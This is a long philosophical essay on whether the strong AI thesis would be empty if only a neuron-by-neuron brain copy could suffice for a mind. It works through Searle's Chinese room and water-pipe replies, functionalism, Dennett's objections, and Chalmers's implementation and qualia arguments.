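# Whether the strong AI thesis is empty if the only sufficient program must copy a human brain

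## What strong AI claims, and what it means to run a program

Strong AI is the thesis in the philosophy of mind that running the right computer program is enough to have a mind, whatever the machine is made of. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) named the thesis and argued against it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His argument, a thought experiment called the Chinese room, has drawn replies ever since.

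The same paper raises a different difficulty in passing. Suppose strong AI is true, but the only program that can produce a mind is one that copies a human brain neuron by neuron. Much of strong AI's appeal was the hope of understanding minds without first understanding brains. If the program must copy a brain, does the claim that the right program is enough for a mind mean anything more than that something organised just like a brain would do what a brain does?

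### Two claims under one name

Searle began by distinguishing weak and strong views of computer models of the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a tool that psychologists can use to state their hypotheses more exactly and to test them. Searle had no objection to that. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, so the program is itself an explanation of how the mind works.

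His working example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat the hamburger? A human reader will answer no, although the story leaves the matter unstated. Schank's program could do the same, because it held a stock of information about restaurants. Partisans of strong AI, as Searle described them, concluded that the machine understood the story. They also concluded that the workings of the machine and its program explained how people understand stories. (He added in a note that he was not pinning either conclusion on Schank himself.)

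The conclusion about the machine is an instance of what can be called the sufficiency claim, that running the right program is enough for a mind. The conclusion about people is an instance of the explanation claim, that the program explains how human minds work. Either claim could be true and the other false. A machine might understand stories in a way no human reader does, and then its program would be enough for understanding but explain nothing about people. Or a program might accurately describe what happens in a human reader, and a computer running it might still understand nothing, because understanding requires something more. A discovery that counts against one claim may therefore not affect the other, so anyone who calls strong AI empty should say which claim they mean.

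Searle's statements of strong AI also vary in strength, as Hauser (1997) showed in *Searle's Chinese Box* by comparing them. The 1980 paper first describes strong AI as the claim that the programmed computer "really is a mind". Later it describes the claim as being that running a formal program with the right inputs and outputs is sufficient for intentionality, and even constitutive of it. Intentionality is the way thoughts and wishes are about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. "Constitutive" is the stronger term, because it means that having intentionality consists in running such a program. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides, but having four sides does not consist in being a square, since other shapes have four sides too. In the same way, a program could be sufficient for a mind even if there were other ways of having one. Van Gulick (1998), in *Chinese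 room argument*, defines strong AI by sufficiency alone, and that definition makes the question about copying brains easiest to state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a sharper version of the sufficiency claim for language, that there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese. This requires only one such program, and on a looser reading the program need only be possible, even if nobody has written it. But the claim covers any system that runs the program, so a single system that ran it without coming to understand Chinese would be a counterexample.

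### The Chinese room

Searle offered himself as the counterexample. He imagines sitting alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises the symbols purely by their shapes. People outside think of the symbols they send in as questions and the symbols they get back as answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, and he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. One common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the paper, and that this system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and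 still not understand Chinese. Another reply, the brain simulator reply, is that the program should imitate the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle made his aside about copying the brain in his answer to this reply.

If the Chinese room argument succeeds, strong AI is false. The aside makes a separate charge, that strong AI would be empty even if it were true. This charge can stand even if the room argument fails.

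### Programs and the things that run them

Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person whose job was to do calculations. During the Second World War Alan Turing wrote instructions in English for people who did codebreaking calculations without needing to know what the calculations were for. In 1948 he described a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by hand, and he wrote one that played chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its operator need not know the rules of chess, or even that the game exists.

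Suppose a clerk has to put a row of numbered cards in order. Starting at the left, the clerk compares the first card with its neighbour on the right and swaps them if the left-hand number is larger, then moves one place to the right and does the same again. At the end of the row, the clerk goes back to the beginning, and stops after a complete pass without a swap. Given the cards 3, 1, 2, the clerk swaps 3 and 1, then 3 and 2, and stops after a second pass with no swaps. A laptop can follow the same procedure. It stores the numbers as patterns of electric charge in a memory chip and swaps two of them by rewriting two locations in memory.

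The program here is the formal description that fits both cases. It specifies the possible states (an order of the numbers, a current position, and whether this pass has included a swap) and the rules for moving from each state to the next, but not the material, such as cardboard or silicon. The laptop implements this program, and so does the clerk together with the cards, so each is a realiser of it. Searle accepted this. In a 2010 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that grouping systems by the program they run ignores their physical makeup. He objected that such a grouping leaves out the biological powers by which brains cause thought.

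A program does not require any particular material, but some materials will not work. Course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library on a later article of Searle's include his condition that the substance must be able to carry the program. The clerk could not use cards written in ink that faded within seconds. The range of suitable materials is still wide. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, an example that Searle adopted.

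A program is abstract and a laptop is a physical object, and the mathematical theory of computation does not cover what it takes for a physical object to implement a program. On the simplest account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, an object implements a program if its physical states can be paired with the program's states so that the physical changes match the program's transitions. Many philosophers find this far too permissive. The choice of account also matters to Searle's argument. Melnyk (1996) argued that Searle's premise that programs are purely formal holds on one account of what a program is and what it is to run one, and that Searle gave no sufficient reason to prefer that account to a rival that does not support his argument.

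Running a program is also different from being described by one. Hydrologists can model a river on a computer, but that doesn't show that the river computes anything. Likewise, an accurate computer model of a brain would not by itself show that the brain runs a program. Searle made a related point about the simulation itself, asking why we should expect a simulated mind to think when a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A defender of strong AI has to answer that thinking is more like sorting than like rain, since a laptop that follows the clerk's procedure really does put the numbers in order.

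The last basic notion is grain, the amount of detail in a description. At a coarse grain, the clerk puts the cards in order. At a finer grain, the clerk compares neighbouring cards and swaps them. At a still finer grain, the clerk's right hand moves ten centimetres, closes on a card and lifts it. The grain determines which systems count as doing the same thing. A second clerk who repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining card matches the first at the coarse grain, but not at the level of comparing and swapping. At the level of hand movements, neither the laptop nor a left-handed clerk with the same instructions matches the first clerk.

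A description can be very detailed and still be a program, provided that it gives states and rules and doesn't specify a material. A brain-level program would be such a description, with parts and rules that correspond one to one to a brain's neurons, or to finer parts, and to their interactions. A typical rule might be that if a unit receives a certain number of signals within a certain number of milliseconds, it sends a signal to certain other units. Under this rule, the units could be cells, transistors, or people with telephones.

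### Functionalism, and the mind as a program

The main reason to expect a mind to have a program coarser than its neurons comes from functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends in turn to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire gets in the way. The firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role in humans, but on this account, if something made of silicon plays it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too.

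The chief rival among materialists was the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against it in 1967 on the grounds that one kind of mental state could occur in systems of different physical make-up, a possibility called multiple realisability. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ a good deal. An identity theorist must find a physical and chemical condition that is present in all of them whenever they are in pain, and in any robot or Martian that could be in pain as well. Since the theory was supposed to cover every mental state, a single state without such a condition would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that Ned Block and Jerry Fodor noted in 1972 that multiple realisability is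 an ordinary idea, since it applies even to mousetraps. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* says that memory is probably multiply realisable but water is not.

Philosophers disagree about how far the mind resembles a mousetrap in this respect, and much of the disagreement is about how finely to describe minds and brains. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that defenders of multiple realisability describe mental states coarsely, so that an octopus and a person share "pain", but describe brains so finely that every small difference counts. They held that mental and neural types do match across species when both are described at the same level of detail. Lawrence Shapiro asked which physical differences should count. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in material but pull corks in the same way, so he would not call them two different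 realisations.

These objections weaken the case for minds in very different materials. They give less support to the view that only a neuron-by-neuron copy would be enough, because the matches Bechtel and Mundale had in mind are between macaque and human brains, which are not copies of each other.

Functionalism need not mention computers, but Putnam's early version, machine state functionalism, did. He proposed that anything with a mind works according to a table of instructions, each of the form "in state S1, on input I1, go to state S2 and give output O1." (He preferred a version in which the table gives the probabilities of the next state and output.) On this view, mental states are the states in the table. Since the table is a program, different sorts of hardware can run it, and anyone who accepts this has strong reason to accept the sufficiency claim. Most functionalists today have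 moved away from the details, partly because each state in the table is a state of the whole system, so the system can be in only one at a time, whereas a person can believe that it is raining and want a coffee at the same moment.

Searle summed up this view as the claim that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. A programmer can understand a program without knowing anything about transistors, so a psychologist should be able to understand the mind without doing neurophysiology. Searle thought the comparison failed in several ways. The same program could run on water pipes, which he thought plainly understand nothing. A program is defined by its form, whereas a belief, such as the belief that it is raining, is defined by what it is about. And the brain's operation produces mental states, whereas a computer does not produce its program in that way.

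The argument from water pipes will not persuade a convinced functionalist, who can reply that pipes in the right arrangement would understand, however odd that sounds. But a functionalist should worry that the slogan suggests the mind has a program that can be described at a much higher level than the neurons, as a sorting procedure can be described at a much higher level than the transistors. The sufficiency claim does not guarantee that the mind has such a program.

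### If only a brain-level program would do

Suppose that no such higher level exists, and that only a brain-level program suffices for a mind. This would be like being unable to sort numbers without reproducing every movement of the clerk's fingers. Nobody has established this premise, and Searle did not believe it, since he thought no program suffices, however closely it follows the brain. The purpose of supposing it, on strong AI's behalf, is to see what would be left of the thesis.

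One response is to accept that the only sufficient program must copy a human brain, and to call the strong AI thesis empty because only the hope of leaving the brain out made it interesting. A defender of strong AI can accept the same premise but deny that the thesis is empty, because a program that copies a brain is still a program, and things other than brains might run it. The remaining option is to reject the premise and argue that a program could be enough for a mind without copying neurons.

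## Searle's objection that copying the brain gives up the project

The charge that strong AI would be "empty" if its program had to copy a brain comes from two answers Searle gave to critics in the 1980 paper, though he never wrote this himself. One answer was to the brain simulator reply and the other was to what he called the many mansions reply, and they raise different objections.

In the brain simulator reply, which Searle attributed to Berkeley and MIT, a brain-level program replaces Schank's, which drew on information about restaurants. The new program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another) of a native Chinese speaker who is reading stories and answering questions about them. It can even be a set of programs running in parallel, if that is how brains work. Supporters of the reply argue that the computer's program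 does not differ from the Chinese brain's program at the level of the synapses, so anyone who denies that the machine understands the stories must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

### The "whole idea" of strong AI

Before answering, Searle said this was an odd reply for a supporter of AI to make. He had thought the "whole idea of strong AI" was that we can know how the mind works without knowing how the brain works. He added that if AI researchers had to learn how the brain works first, "we wouldn't bother with AI."

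Searle's brief remark has an argument behind it. Searle took the comparison of mind and brain to program and hardware to assume that the essence of the mental is a level of computation that different brain processes can carry out. If the only sufficient program copies the brain neuron by neuron, the theory no longer has a separate mental level and only describes neurons, without identifying them as neurons.

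Searle's point can be taken further than he took it. No two Chinese speakers have identically wired brains, so a program that copies one speaker's brain neuron by neuron does not copy the other's. Comparing the two programs would not reveal what the speakers have in common when they both understand the same story. According to the hypothesis about levels, what they have in common is a program that both run at a higher level. A supporter who falls back on copying can no longer give that answer, and so loses a good part of the explanation claim. The sufficiency claim is less vulnerable, because Searle's remark concerns what researchers need to know, and a program could be enough for a mind even if nobody could write it without a lifetime of neurophysiology.

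The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who by his own count had published seven criticisms of the Chinese room, did not think strong AI had to leave the brain out. In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, which followed a review by Searle in November 1995, Dennett wrote that the old style of AI, which pictured a thinker as a walking encyclopedia, was dead. He said that strong AI was alive and that computational neuroscience was a brand of it. He named himself, Francis Crick, Gerald Edelman and the Churchlands as people who were doing it.

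Searle answered that a scientist can build computer models of neurons without believing that the right program is all there is to having a mind. He said that Crick and Edelman did not believe it. That seems right, since weak AI already covers such models. But he acknowledged that some experts in computational neuroscience do believe in strong AI. They hold the combination he had found odd in 1980, and he did not accuse them of contradicting themselves. So I take the "whole idea" remark as a fair account of why strong AI appealed to people in 1980, not as part of the definition of the thesis.

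### The water pipes

Searle's main answer to the brain simulator reply is that even a copy of the brain's firings would not be enough to produce understanding. In place of the room full of symbols, he imagines a man who speaks only English operating a set of water pipes with valves. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in a program, written in English, which valves to turn on and off. Once he has turned on all the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the far end.

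Searle then argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, since the man only follows English instructions about valves and the pipes don't understand anything either. He finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand it, and he answers this as he answered the same suggestion about the room. In principle the man could memorize the layout of the pipes and perform all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese.

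Searle concluded from this that the brain simulator simulates the wrong things about the brain. It reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states." The pipes have every formal property the reply requires, so if they understand nothing, those properties are not enough for understanding.

In an interview, Almond (2009) asked Searle about a computer model based on a scan of a human brain, detailed down to the atoms or further if necessary. Searle answered that it made no difference whether the simulation worked at the level of neurons or subatomic particles. He said we could simulate the digestion of a pizza just as exactly, but nobody would expect the computer to digest a real pizza.

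Lifelike behaviour would not have changed Searle's view either. In his 1980 paper, he considered a robot that behaves just like a human being and has a computer in its skull programmed with all the synapses of a human brain. He agreed that we could not resist crediting this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it, but thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He thought we have no such reason to stop crediting apes and dogs with minds, because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

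The force of the water-pipe case depends on the claim that the man and the pipes together understand nothing, which commentators disputed at once. Donald Walter, a brain researcher in Los Angeles, pointed out that neither the metal strip in a thermostat nor the furnace can keep a room at the right temperature alone, but the two together can. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, challenged the memorising step. He argued that a system can have abilities its host lacks, since a program may be able to sort a list when the hardware running it cannot. If so, the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that the system he runs in his head is ignorant too.

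These replies show that Searle needs more than the man's ignorance to make his case, though they don't show that the pipes would understand. In a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but he added that neither the man nor the larger system has any way of attaching meanings to the Chinese symbols. His objection therefore depends again on his general argument that formal rules never yield meaning, which he meant to apply to every program, whether or not it copies a brain.

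### If AI is whatever produces a mind

The many mansions reply, also from Berkeley, abandons the idea that the program is what matters. Its supporters argue that Searle's argument applies only to today's technology. They say engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes he thinks are essential to a mind, and that this will be artificial intelligence.

Searle's only objection to this was that it "trivializes" strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. The original claim, that mental processes are computations over formally defined elements, was interesting because it was precise enough for someone to try to refute, as Searle had. Nobody could do that with the redefined claim that a device with whatever it takes to produce a mind will produce one.

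Searle could be relaxed about the reply because he had never denied that people might build a mind. He wrote that a machine could obviously think, since we are such machines. His answer was again "obviously, yes" for a man-made machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites (the fibres that carry signals from and to a neuron). He reasoned that "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects."

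Searle also allowed that other kinds of chemistry might produce a mind, and that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He considered this a question for experiment, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He granted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that can be described at some level as running a program, "since we are the instantiations of any number of computer programs". Nearly thirty years later he told Almond that any normal human being is a "thinking computer", because humans can add one and one.

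After these concessions, Searle still denied only that anything could think solely because it ran the right program. His "trivializes" charge therefore does not straightforwardly apply to a brain-level program, which is still a computation over formally defined elements and so falls under the precise thesis he wanted to keep. The charge works against people who would copy the brain only when combined with his water-pipe example.

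### The two answers as a dilemma

What follows is a reconstruction, since Searle did not set out the argument in this form.

1. Either the program that copies the brain stays purely formal, or its supporters enlarge it to include the brain's causal powers.
2. If it stays formal, a system of water pipes can run it, and the pipes understand nothing. Running it is then not enough for a mind, and strong AI is false.
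3. If it includes the brain's causal powers, whatever has it will have a mind. But Searle believes this too, as does everyone who thinks that brains produce minds.
4. So strong AI is either false or something that nobody denies.

In the second case the thesis is trivially true. What both sides accept already entails it, so asserting it adds nothing.

Most of the dispute will be over the second step, which depends on whether the pipes understand. The third step is harder to fault, but I doubt that many defenders of strong AI would want to add the brain's biochemistry to the program. A program is specified independently of any material, so the result would not be a program. Defenders will therefore keep the program formal and insist that the pipes, or some less strange system running it, would understand. Searle's "whole idea" remark still applies to them, because even if they are right about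 the pipes, their thesis no longer spares anyone the study of the brain. Whether that makes it empty depends on what "empty" means.

### The charge of hidden dualism

Searle also argued that strong AI only makes sense if the brain doesn't matter to the mind. If having a mind consists in running a program, the brain is just one of indefinitely many kinds of machine that can run it. Descartes's immaterial soul could run it, and so could Hegel's world spirit. Searle called this a form of dualism because on this view the mind has no intrinsic connection with the actual properties of the brain, although he admitted that it doesn't involve two sorts of substance, as Descartes's version did. He found it funny, or at least telling, that writers on AI so often denounced dualism.

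People who would copy the brain can no longer say that the brain doesn't matter to the study of the mind, but they still have to say that its biochemistry doesn't matter to having a mind. Searle calls this second claim dualism, but I'm not sure that weakens it much. We can say that sorting cards doesn't depend on what the cards are made of without being dualists about sorting.

The underlying disagreement is over whether the mind depends on biochemistry. Searle thought it as likely to do so as lactation or photosynthesis, and nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk. Zenon Pylyshyn, in a commentary published with the 1980 paper, replied that milk is a substance, defined by its physical and chemical properties. He asked whether Searle thought intentionality was also a substance, which a chemist could detect by titrating brain tissue.

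### Which causal powers?

Searle holds that a machine needs causal powers equal to those of brains in order to think. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, calls this Searle's "positive" view and separates it from his attack on strong AI. Critics have charged that this view is empty too. Saying that a mind needs the right causal powers seems to tell us very little until somebody names those powers.

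Pylyshyn asked whether the right kind of stuff was groups of cells, single neurons, protein molecules, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen. He argued that the wrong kind of stuff could simulate whichever level Searle named. John Marshall, who also commented in 1980, thought that Searle had undermined his own position by allowing minds with a different chemistry. Marshall asked how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon without an abstract description of what it shared with ours. Such a description would name no material. Marshall's point doesn't prove that the description would be a program, though supporters of strong AI would want it to be one.

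Dennett made the most detailed attack in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that a program has no causal powers by itself, but argued that a physical machine running one has many. Such a machine can actually control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling it, and Dennett called powers of this kind "control powers". According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could duplicate all the control powers of a human brain (as could a suitably speeded-up contraption of beer cans). The chip could control everything a human body did, including what it said about its own feelings. Searle still held that the body might have no mind if the chip lacked some further causal powers of the brain.

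Dennett asked where those further powers would show up. He argued that if they are physical, they must have physical effects that outsiders could in principle detect. If only the subject can detect them, they begin to look non-physical, which makes Searle look like a dualist himself. Dennett saw no need for them. He wrote that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and that anyone whose artificial brain had all the control powers of a natural one would have a mind.

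Searle replied that he was talking about nothing mysterious. Neurons cause conscious states such as thirst, and these states are higher-level features of the brain. Similarly, the behaviour of molecules causes the liquidity of water, and liquidity is a feature of the water. He saw nothing absurd in two systems behaving alike when only one had a mind. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance while working on different principles.

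Searle never meant his claim about equal causal powers to be informative. In 1980 he called it a "trivial consequence" of the fact that brains produce minds, and he later repeated the phrase to Dennett. If brains cause minds, anything else that causes minds must also have the power to do so. Replying to the 1980 commentators, he admitted that he didn't know how the brain does it. He relied on a separate argument, the Chinese room, against strong AI, and said the commentators misunderstood him if they took the brain's causal powers, by themselves, as an argument against it.

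This defence is reasonable, but a supporter of strong AI can accept the trivial claim word for word and add that running the right program is what gives a system those powers. Hauser accused Searle of equivocating on the phrase about causal powers equal to those of brains. "Equal" could mean "enough to produce a mind", in which case the claim is trivial and rules nothing out. It could also mean having the particular neurobiological powers of brains. The claim would then rule out a great deal, but it would no longer be trivial, and Searle could not say which powers those were. He seems to have needed this stronger meaning when he wrote that stones, toilet paper and water pipes were "the wrong kind of stuff".

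The locomotive example supports Searle only in part. It shows that different mechanisms can produce the same performance, so we cannot infer a mind from behaviour alone. But an engineer can open the two locomotives and point to the boiler in one and the motor in the other, whereas Searle had nothing comparable to point to in the brain.

Searle came closest to explaining what he meant in his answer to the philosopher John Haugeland, another of the 1980 commentators. Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A demon who knows only English makes up for this by stimulating the neurons as if they had fired. Haugeland argued that she would still understand Chinese, although her neurons had lost the causal powers that Searle thought essential. Searle agreed that she would understand, but said her neurons still had the right powers and only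 needed some help. He added, more generally, that a simulation at a low enough level "to reproduce the causes and not merely describe them" will reproduce the effects as well. The discussion continued in 1982, when Steven Savitt published a commentary called *Searle's demon and the brain simulator* and Searle (1982) took up Haugeland's commentary again in *The Chinese room revisited*.

Searle's distinction between reproducing causes and describing them explains how he could say this and still tell Almond that simulating every subatomic particle would not be enough. The computer model describes the brain in great detail, whereas the demon acts on real neurons. The water pipes are harder to classify, because real water runs through real connections, one for each synapse, even though a man with a rule book works the valves. Searle thought that the pipes reproduced only the form of what neurons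 do. Someone who thinks that the pattern of causes produces a mind could answer that any system with that pattern reproduces the causes that matter.

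## First defence: a program that copies a brain is still only a program

The philosopher David Chalmers gives this defence in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). He argued that some program is enough for a mind, and offered as proof a program that copies a brain. He never claimed that only a copy would do, but his argument would work just as well if that were so. This makes it a natural defence for anyone who accepts that the program must copy a brain but denies that this leaves strong AI empty. Chalmers wrote the paper in 1993, and other writers had cited it for years before the Journal of Cognitive Science published it with commentaries.

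### When a physical system runs a program

The argument rests on Chalmers's account of implementation, on which a physical system implements a program when the system's pattern of cause and effect mirrors the program's formal structure. He makes this exact for finite-state automata, which are very simple programs with a limited number of internal states, inputs and outputs. For each combination of state and input, an automaton has a rule like those in Putnam's table. Chalmers writes each rule as (S, I) → (S′, O′), where S′ is the next state and O′ the output.

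The automaton for a desk lamp with a push button has two internal states (OFF and ON), two inputs (PRESS and NO PRESS) and two outputs (DARK and LIGHT). One of its four rules is (OFF, PRESS) → (ON, LIGHT). For the lamp to implement this automaton, a mapping f must pair the lamp's physical states, inputs and outputs with those of the automaton. For every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′), whenever the lamp is in a physical state that f pairs with S and gets an input that f pairs with I, the two together must reliably cause a physical state that f pairs with S′ and an output that f pairs with O′.

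Many physical states can count as OFF, since the lamp may be warm or cold, clean or dusty. The word "reliably" matters too. The rule about pressing has to be true of the lamp even on a night when nobody presses the button. (This requirement is Chalmers's main answer to Putnam and Searle, who each argued that almost any object, such as a wall, can count as running almost any program.)

A single label like OFF is a poor description of a whole brain, so Chalmers moves on to what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list, [S¹, S², S³, …], with one entry for each part, and each entry has a limited number of possible values. The rules determine each part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the input. A physical system that implements the automaton must have parts that correspond to the entries, and Chalmers says the natural requirement is that each part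 occupy its own region of space.

Suppose there are three units, A, B and C, and each is either firing (1) or quiet (0). A fires at the next step if a signal comes from outside. B fires at the next step if A is firing now. C fires at the next step if A and B are both firing now. All three start quiet, and two signals arrive in a row, followed by a step with no signal. The state [A, B, C] goes from [0, 0, 0] to [1, 0, 0], then to [1, 1, 0], then to [0, 1, 1]. C fires at the last step because two signals came in a row.

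Three units with two values each can together be in eight states. We could give each of the eight a single label and write a finite-state automaton with the same inputs and outputs. A dial with eight positions could implement that automaton, if the signals turned it the right way. But the dial couldn't implement the three-unit automaton, because it has no separate parts that act on one another. This is one reason Chalmers prefers combinatorial-state automata, which specify how a system's parts produce its behaviour as well as what the behaviour is.

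A brain-level program would be the same sort of thing as the three-unit program, but with roughly a hundred billion units and far more complicated rules. Chalmers calls a computation "simply an abstract specification of causal organization", and both programs fit that description equally well.

### From the brain's organisation to strong AI

Chalmers calls a system's causal organisation its "causal topology". Moving or stretching a system doesn't change its causal topology, and neither does replacing a neuron with a silicon chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves causal topology. Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane in a hangar can have the same causal topology it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If we gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces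 of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food.

Chalmers thinks that minds are different, and his argument for strong AI goes like this:

1. Mental properties are organisational invariants, so any system with the causal organisation of a brain also has the brain's mental properties.
2. A combinatorial-state automaton can specify the causal organisation of a brain, with an entry for each part and rules for how the parts interact.
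3. Any system that implements this automaton has the brain's causal organisation, and therefore its mental properties.
4. So there is a program that is enough for a mind.

Chalmers writes that this establishes the view Searle called strong AI, "that there exists some computation such that any implementation of the computation possesses mentality." That is the sufficiency claim almost word for word. The computation is a brain-level program, since he arrives at it by writing down the "fine-grained causal topology of a brain".

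Copying the brain makes Chalmers's proof possible, though Searle regarded it as a retreat. Chalmers can show that a sufficient program exists without a theory of how people understand stories or recognise faces, just as someone who can't read Hungarian can be sure that a photocopy of a Hungarian letter contains everything in the original. Chalmers also doesn't have to know which level of the brain matters. He guesses that it is "probably the neural level or higher", and if it turned out to be lower, a program could copy that level instead.

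A brain can be described as an automaton only if each part has a limited number of states that affect other parts. Voltages in neurons vary continuously, but Chalmers replies that brains are noisy and the noise would swamp any difference in the tenth decimal place. The automaton might not do exactly what a particular brain did on a particular occasion, but it would do something the brain could have done if the noise had been slightly different.

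The claim that mental properties are organisational invariants is much more controversial, and Chalmers defends it separately for two kinds of mental property. Psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception, are defined by what a state does. If David Armstrong and David Lewis were right that a belief is simply a state with certain causes and effects, then any system with the same pattern of causes and effects will have the same beliefs. Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend on the surroundings. Knowing that it is raining, for example, requires rain as well as whatever the brain or program contributes.

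Phenomenal properties concern how a state feels. Chalmers doubts that anyone can define the feel of a headache by what the headache causes, so he needs another argument for phenomenal properties.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995) set out that argument in full in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. He argued against the view that a silicon system could have exactly the same organisation as a human brain and yet feel nothing, or see blue where the human sees red.

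Chalmers begins with the system that feels nothing. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a man's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to electrical and chemical signals by sending out the same signals as the neuron it replaces. By the end the man has no neurons left, and according to the opponent he no longer feels anything. If so, his experience might have vanished all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because we could then turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single cell.

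The alternative is that experience faded gradually. Chalmers imagines someone halfway along, called Joe, at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only a dull pink. He describes many different shades of red, though most look alike to him. He complains about the noise, but he hears only a distant rumble. Joe is attentive and reasons as well as anyone else, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Some patients who have gone blind also insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded.

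The dancing qualia argument is aimed at both kinds of opponent. Suppose that Bob sees red when he looks at an apple, and that a silicon system with the same organisation sees blue. Imagine a series of systems between the two, each with a further tenth of Bob's brain replaced by silicon. An experience can't change from red to blue in ten steps that are each too small to notice. So two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences, though only a tenth of their makeup differs. For simplicity, suppose the first is Bob as he is now and the second sees blue.

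Surgeons then build the silicon circuit that makes the difference between the two. They install it in Bob's head next to the neural circuit that does the same job, with a switch that connects one circuit or the other to the rest of his brain. With the neural circuit connected, Bob sees the apple as red. When someone flips the switch, Bob becomes the same, in every way that matters, as the system that sees blue, so he sees blue. If someone keeps flipping the switch, red and blue will "dance" before his eyes.

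But the two circuits do exactly the same job, so the rest of Bob's brain carries on as if nobody had touched the switch. He shows no surprise. If anyone asks, he says the apple has looked red the whole time. Chalmers thinks it absurd that a rational person who is paying full attention could fail to notice such a change. He concludes that the two systems never differed in what they experienced. The same reasoning works if the silicon circuit makes Bob's experience faint instead of blue.

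Chalmers accepts that this is an argument about what is plausible, not a proof. He also points out that the molecules in our brains change all the time while our neurons keep doing the same jobs. He warns that if experience depended on such material details, our own qualia might be changing back and forth now without our ever knowing.

### Would Bob notice?

One reply to the argument is that Bob would notice but couldn't tell anyone. Searle described such a case in 1992, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. As the chips go in, you realise that you are going blind. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your voice say, beyond your control, that you see a red object.

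Chalmers replies that this patient has nothing to think the new thoughts with. His remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the chips, when he would have been calmly looking at things, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the panic to the chips.

This reply assumes that noticing a change must make some difference to what goes on in the brain, apart from the difference in material. Chalmers says that noticing should be defined by its function, but someone who thinks that feelings depend on biochemistry can disagree. They can say that shock depends on biochemistry too, and that Bob might feel shocked without any change in how his brain processes information. But then Bob's shock could have no effect on anything he says or does, including what he says about being shocked.

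The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) objected to the set-up in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper. He argued that if feeling depends on something physical that the silicon lacks, only Bob could detect the feeling coming and going. Bob could do nothing to settle the matter, because the thought experiment stipulates that his behaviour stays the same. Harnad concluded that Chalmers had already put his conclusion into the premise.

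Harnad is right about Bob's testimony. Chalmers writes that there would be no point in doing the experiment, because we know that the subject would report a constant red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the report can't be strong evidence for his view if his opponents expect exactly the same report. He can still argue that it would be very strange for people's experiences to differ so completely from their judgments about them.

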